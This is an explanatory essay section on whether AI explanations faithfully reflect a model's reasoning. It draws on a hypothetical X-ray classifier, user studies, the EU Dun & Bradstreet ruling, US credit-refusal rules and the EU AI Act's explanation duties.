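The 100 X-rays from the simulatability example show how an unfaithful text can help. The tube-detecting classifier is right about 70 of them, but wrongly flags 20 that show only a tube and misses 10 that show only a collapsed lung. A language model writes a sentence about the supposed collapse for each of the 60 flagged images.

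Suppose a busy radiologist accepts every verdict unless the text is clearly wrong. In the 20 images with only a tube, the radiologist looks where the text describes a collapsed lung, sees a healthy one and rejects the verdict. This raises accuracy from 70% to 90%, although the text doesn't mention the tubes. The helpful sentences are the false ones, which would lower the text's score for input-description accuracy. They help because the radiologist checks them against the image.

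In some experiments, the AI had no reasoning for an explanation to describe faithfully. Buçinca and colleagues simulated their AI, and its explanations still affected people's decisions. Decision studies therefore can't show that an explanation is faithful, even when people's accuracy improves.

A complete list of a model's weights is a faithful explanation, but it is too long to use. Shorter faithful explanations can also fail to help. A faithful highlight may show a sensible reason for a wrong answer, as with the film review. Mishra and colleagues cite a study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which showing people how a model reached its prediction could make them less likely to notice large errors, because they concentrated on the model rather than the case.

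Clinicians may miss a serious fault in a model even when an explanation reveals it. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the images in Jabbour and colleagues' study showed that the biased models were using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The images should have warned the clinicians, but their diagnoses didn't improve significantly.

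Fok and Weld limit their argument to single decisions and accept that faithful explanations may help people understand an AI's abilities over time. That understanding matters in the X-ray example, where the checkable text doesn't help the 10 patients with a collapsed lung and no tube, because the classifier never flags them and so produces no text. A radiologist who knew that the classifier detects only tubes would know that a missing flag doesn't rule out a collapsed lung in a patient who hasn't been treated yet.

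## Explainability claims about deployed systems

In the hospital example, the announcement that the classifier "gives correct explanations nine times in ten" was wrong, because the hospital had tested only the text of a separate model. If real organisations make the same mistake, scores for input-description accuracy inflate what the public hears about AI products. That charge depends on four claims:

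1. Researchers score how accurately an explanation describes the input.
2. They present the result as evidence that the system is explainable or trustworthy.
3. A company selling a product, or a body approving one, relies on that evidence.
4. Users or regulators come to believe something false about how the system decides.

The evidence is good for the first claim, mixed for the second, missing for the third and mostly indirect for the fourth.

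### From a score to a misled user

Reference-based scores are common in deepfake detection, recommendation and several other fields, though nobody has counted the papers that rely on them. Researchers differ in how they present the results. The deepfake contest's organisers asked for explanations of a system's reasoning, while Filippov and colleagues, Apostolidis and colleagues, and Qiu stated the limits of their results.

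Some of the confusion comes from definitions. In *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability*, Sovrano, Sapienza and colleagues (2021) looked for explainability metrics suited to the EU's then-proposed AI Act. They define explainability as the potential of information to be used for explaining, and treat truthfulness as a separate property because many good scientific explanations have turned out to be wrong. They therefore left out "soundness", which an earlier survey had counted as part of fidelity.

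This choice could matter because the researchers expected technical standards to certify how explainable a system is. They wanted a metric to help people assess risks to their rights, work for every kind of AI the Act covers, suit different audiences, and be open and reproducible. They did not explicitly require the explanation to be true of the model. The first requirement arguably implies it, since nobody could assess the risk of relying on the tube-detecting classifier from a text about lungs. But a standard that left this out could allow the hospital's text to be certified.

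A research score could reach an approved product this way, but none of the studies described above traces a reference-based score to a company's marketing or to an approval, whether for a medical device, a deepfake detector or a self-driving car. Companies may well make such claims, but the third link is an inference until someone compares a product's wording with the evaluation behind it.

There is experimental evidence for the fourth link. In one experiment, GPT-4's explanations made volunteers more confident but hardly more accurate. This shows that explanations can mislead people in a study, but not how often a product's marketing misleads people.

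Researchers could test directly, and fairly cheaply, whether a product's web page misleads radiologists. They could show radiologists the page and some explained X-rays, then ask whether the classifier would still flag an image if the lung were healthy and the tube remained. A second group could do the same with one sentence added to the page, saying that a separate model wrote the explanations. If the groups answered differently, the original wording would have misled some of the first group.

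### A refused phone contract

A company can also give a misleading explanation without any research score. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The dispute reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled on it in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

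The company told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" in calculating her score. According to the Vienna court that referred the case, this information suggested that CK was creditworthy, while the "actual" profiling had found that she was not.

In this documented case, an explanation from a deployed system apparently did not match the decision. The Court of Justice discussed the mismatch on the assumption that the Vienna court was right, and did not establish it independently. The case is some evidence that a wrong explanation can reach a customer, but it involves no reference-based score, so it can't support the first two links.

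In 2019, an Austrian court found that the company had not given CK enough information to understand how it had arrived at the score. When CK tried to have that decision enforced, Vienna's city council refused because it considered the company's obligation met, although the company had given CK nothing new since the decision. The council thus accepted an explanation that a court had already found inadequate, though the judgment doesn't show that the council held a false belief about the scoring method.

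The Vienna court then asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert's answer included the data used, the formula, the value assigned to CK for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check whether the explanation was accurate. This would test faithfulness, because a false formula would probably fail to reproduce the other scores.

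### What European data protection law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that this means an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. An accurate description of the person is therefore not enough, because a company could correctly list someone's age and address without explaining how those facts affected their score.

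The judgment explicitly separates the right to an explanation of the process from people's right to see their personal data, which are the input, and check that they are correct. The two rights come from different parts of the same article.

A faithful explanation can still be inadequate. The court ruled out simply sending someone a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. It suggested that a company might instead tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result, for example, "With four years at your current address instead of one, your score would have been high enough." This is a counterfactual explanation, which an engineer could check by changing the address history and running the system again.

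A company may object that explaining an automated credit decision would reveal trade secrets. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must then give the information to the relevant authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see. A regulator can therefore check an explanation against details that the customer never receives.

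### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

In the US, lenders who refuse an application must disclose the principal reasons. In its official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates consumer lending, requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Lenders need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so they can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that it was too short.

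Suppose a lender adds up points for three factors and requires 60. The official interpretation allows lenders to choose reasons by comparing an applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the minimum. These figures are invented:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for applicants who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of car | 2 | 11 | 9 |
| Length of residence | 12 | 13 | 1 |
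| Payment record | 40 | 37 | None |
| Total | 54 | 61 | |

The notice should give the age of the car as a reason, because with 11 points for the car the applicant would have had 63 and passed. Giving "low savings" as a reason would break the rule because the system doesn't score savings, even though the applicant may have very little saved and this might look like a better reason to refuse a loan. The official interpretation uses almost the same example as the car, requiring lenders to disclose "age of automobile" even if applicants may not see its connection with creditworthiness.

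Here the evidence supports the claim that the notice explains the decision, because the reasons come from the same points that produced the refusal. The notice would also pass a version of the model-swap test, because another lender that scored savings instead of cars and refused the same applicant would have to give a different reason.

Similarly, if an application passes a lender's automated score and an employee then rejects it, the reasons given must come from the employee's review. The lender can't meet the duty to explain a refusal by passing on the key factors behind the applicant's credit score, because those factors explain the score and may not explain the refusal. It also can't tick the nearest reason on a sample form if that isn't the factor it actually used, according to the copy of the regulation published by CustomsMobile.

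The choice of comparison group can still change which reasons a notice gives, as in the bank's procedure for choosing reasons. The rules allow comparison with all applicants or with those who barely passed, so a notice may comply with the law and still omit the factor the applicant most wants to know.

In May 2025, the CFPB withdrew some of its guidance on these duties. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists a 2022 circular about credit decisions based on complex algorithms, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists a 2023 circular about the sample forms. Lenders' duty to describe the factors they actually used doesn't come from those circulars.

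### The EU AI Act

The AI Act has two relevant articles. Article 13 protects deployers, which are organisations, such as hospitals, that use an AI system. Article 86 protects the people affected by a deployer's decisions.

The European Commission's *Article 13* requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions for use must cover the system's accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. They must also describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. Because of this qualification, the article doesn't clearly require every system to explain each output.

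An accurate description of the input could help meet this duty. A radiologist who learns from the text where to look may well find it easier to use a flag appropriately. But the description couldn't replace the rest of the instructions. If the maker of the hospital's classifier knew that the system detects only tubes, the maker would have to disclose that it may miss collapsed lungs in untreated patients, however well the accompanying text described the images.

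The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also be based on the output of a system in one of the high-risk categories in Annex III of the AI Act, which include biometric identification and credit scoring. One of these categories is exempt, and the right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

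A description of the input alone doesn't explain the system's role, so it can't satisfy the first part. The second part is less clear, because the deployer makes the decision. An employer might reject an applicant after reading an AI system's ranking and truthfully give lack of experience as the main element of that decision, even if the ranking depended on something else. The article doesn't state how much of the system's reasoning the employer must explain. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge decisions effectively, which would favour a demanding reading.

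The Article 86 right may also add little in practice to the equivalent right in the GDPR, according to AlgoSoc. But the GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so Article 86 may matter most where a person makes the final decision with an AI system's help.

An amendment published by the Council of the European Union (2026) postpones Article 13 to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. It postpones the article to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

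Article 86, the right to an explanation, is not on the list of postponed provisions, so it keeps the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026, as the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows. The Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), an Austrian consumer manual written before the amendment, gives the same date. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. This most naturally means that people can't use the right before then, although the amendment doesn't say so directly.

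If a high-risk system is already on the market when the rules start to apply, the Act generally covers it only after a significant change in its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

| Duty | What the explanation must cover | When it applies | Is an accurate description of the input enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, as interpreted in 2025 | Procedure and principles actually applied | Now | No |
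| US credit rules | Principal reasons, from the factors actually used | Now | No |
| AI Act, Article 13 | What deployers need to interpret and use the output | From December 2027 or August 2028 | No, but it may help |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the decision's main elements | August 2026 on paper, probably December 2027 in effect | No for the system's role; unclear for the main elements |

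### When a description is all the developer promises

Some developers promise only evidence that users can check. A company might advertise a deepfake detector that "points out visible flaws so that you can examine the image yourself". This claim is about the image, not the detector's reasoning, so the right test is whether the flaws are really there. The company would need to study users' decisions only if it also claimed that users become better at spotting fakes.

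A company whose product lists the flaws in a picture could reasonably call it explainable under some definitions. Sovrano and colleagues list five philosophical theories of explanation, including one in which explaining means describing causes and another in which it means answering questions to produce understanding. A list of flaws answers the question "What is wrong with this picture?", so the company could call it an explanation under the second theory.

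The defence fails once the company claims to report the detector's reasons, and a small change of wording can introduce that claim. "This image is fake, and the hand has six fingers" makes two claims about the image, while "We flagged this image because the hand has six fingers" also makes a claim about the detector. Many users probably won't notice the change, so a careful company would tell them that the list may not contain the detector's reasons.

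Developers can avoid most of the problem by limiting each claim to what its test measured. The first row of the table below is the invented hospital case. The other rows use research results, which a company could cite only for the same system and a similar task.

| What the test found | A claim that goes too far | A claim that fits |
|---|---|---|
| A text described the collapsed lung correctly in 72 of 80 flagged X-rays | "Our classifier gives correct explanations nine times in ten" | "A separate model describes each flagged X-ray. In 72 of 80 images with a collapsed lung, it described the collapse correctly. It does not report why the classifier flagged the image" |
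| EwF's verdicts matched the detector's on 88.0% to 98.8% of test images | "The text reveals the detector's reasoning" | "The text usually gives the same verdict as the detector" |
| GPT-5.2's explanations raised other models' accuracy at predicting its answers from 72.5% to 82.1% | "The explanations show what caused each answer" | "In tests, the explanations helped other language models predict answers to related questions" |
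| People judged car prices correctly 65.4% of the time with explanations and 62.5% without | "Explanations help people catch the AI's mistakes" | "People were slightly more accurate with explanations, mainly because they accepted more of the AI's correct advice" |

A fair claim must also state which inputs the test covered. All 80 of the hospital's X-rays showed a collapsed lung, so the test couldn't reveal whether the text describes a collapse when there is none. Suppose the hospital added 20 flagged images of healthy lungs and the text described a collapse in 15 of them. The text would be right about 77 of the 100 images, but the hospital would have to tell radiologists that the text was wrong about most of the healthy lungs.
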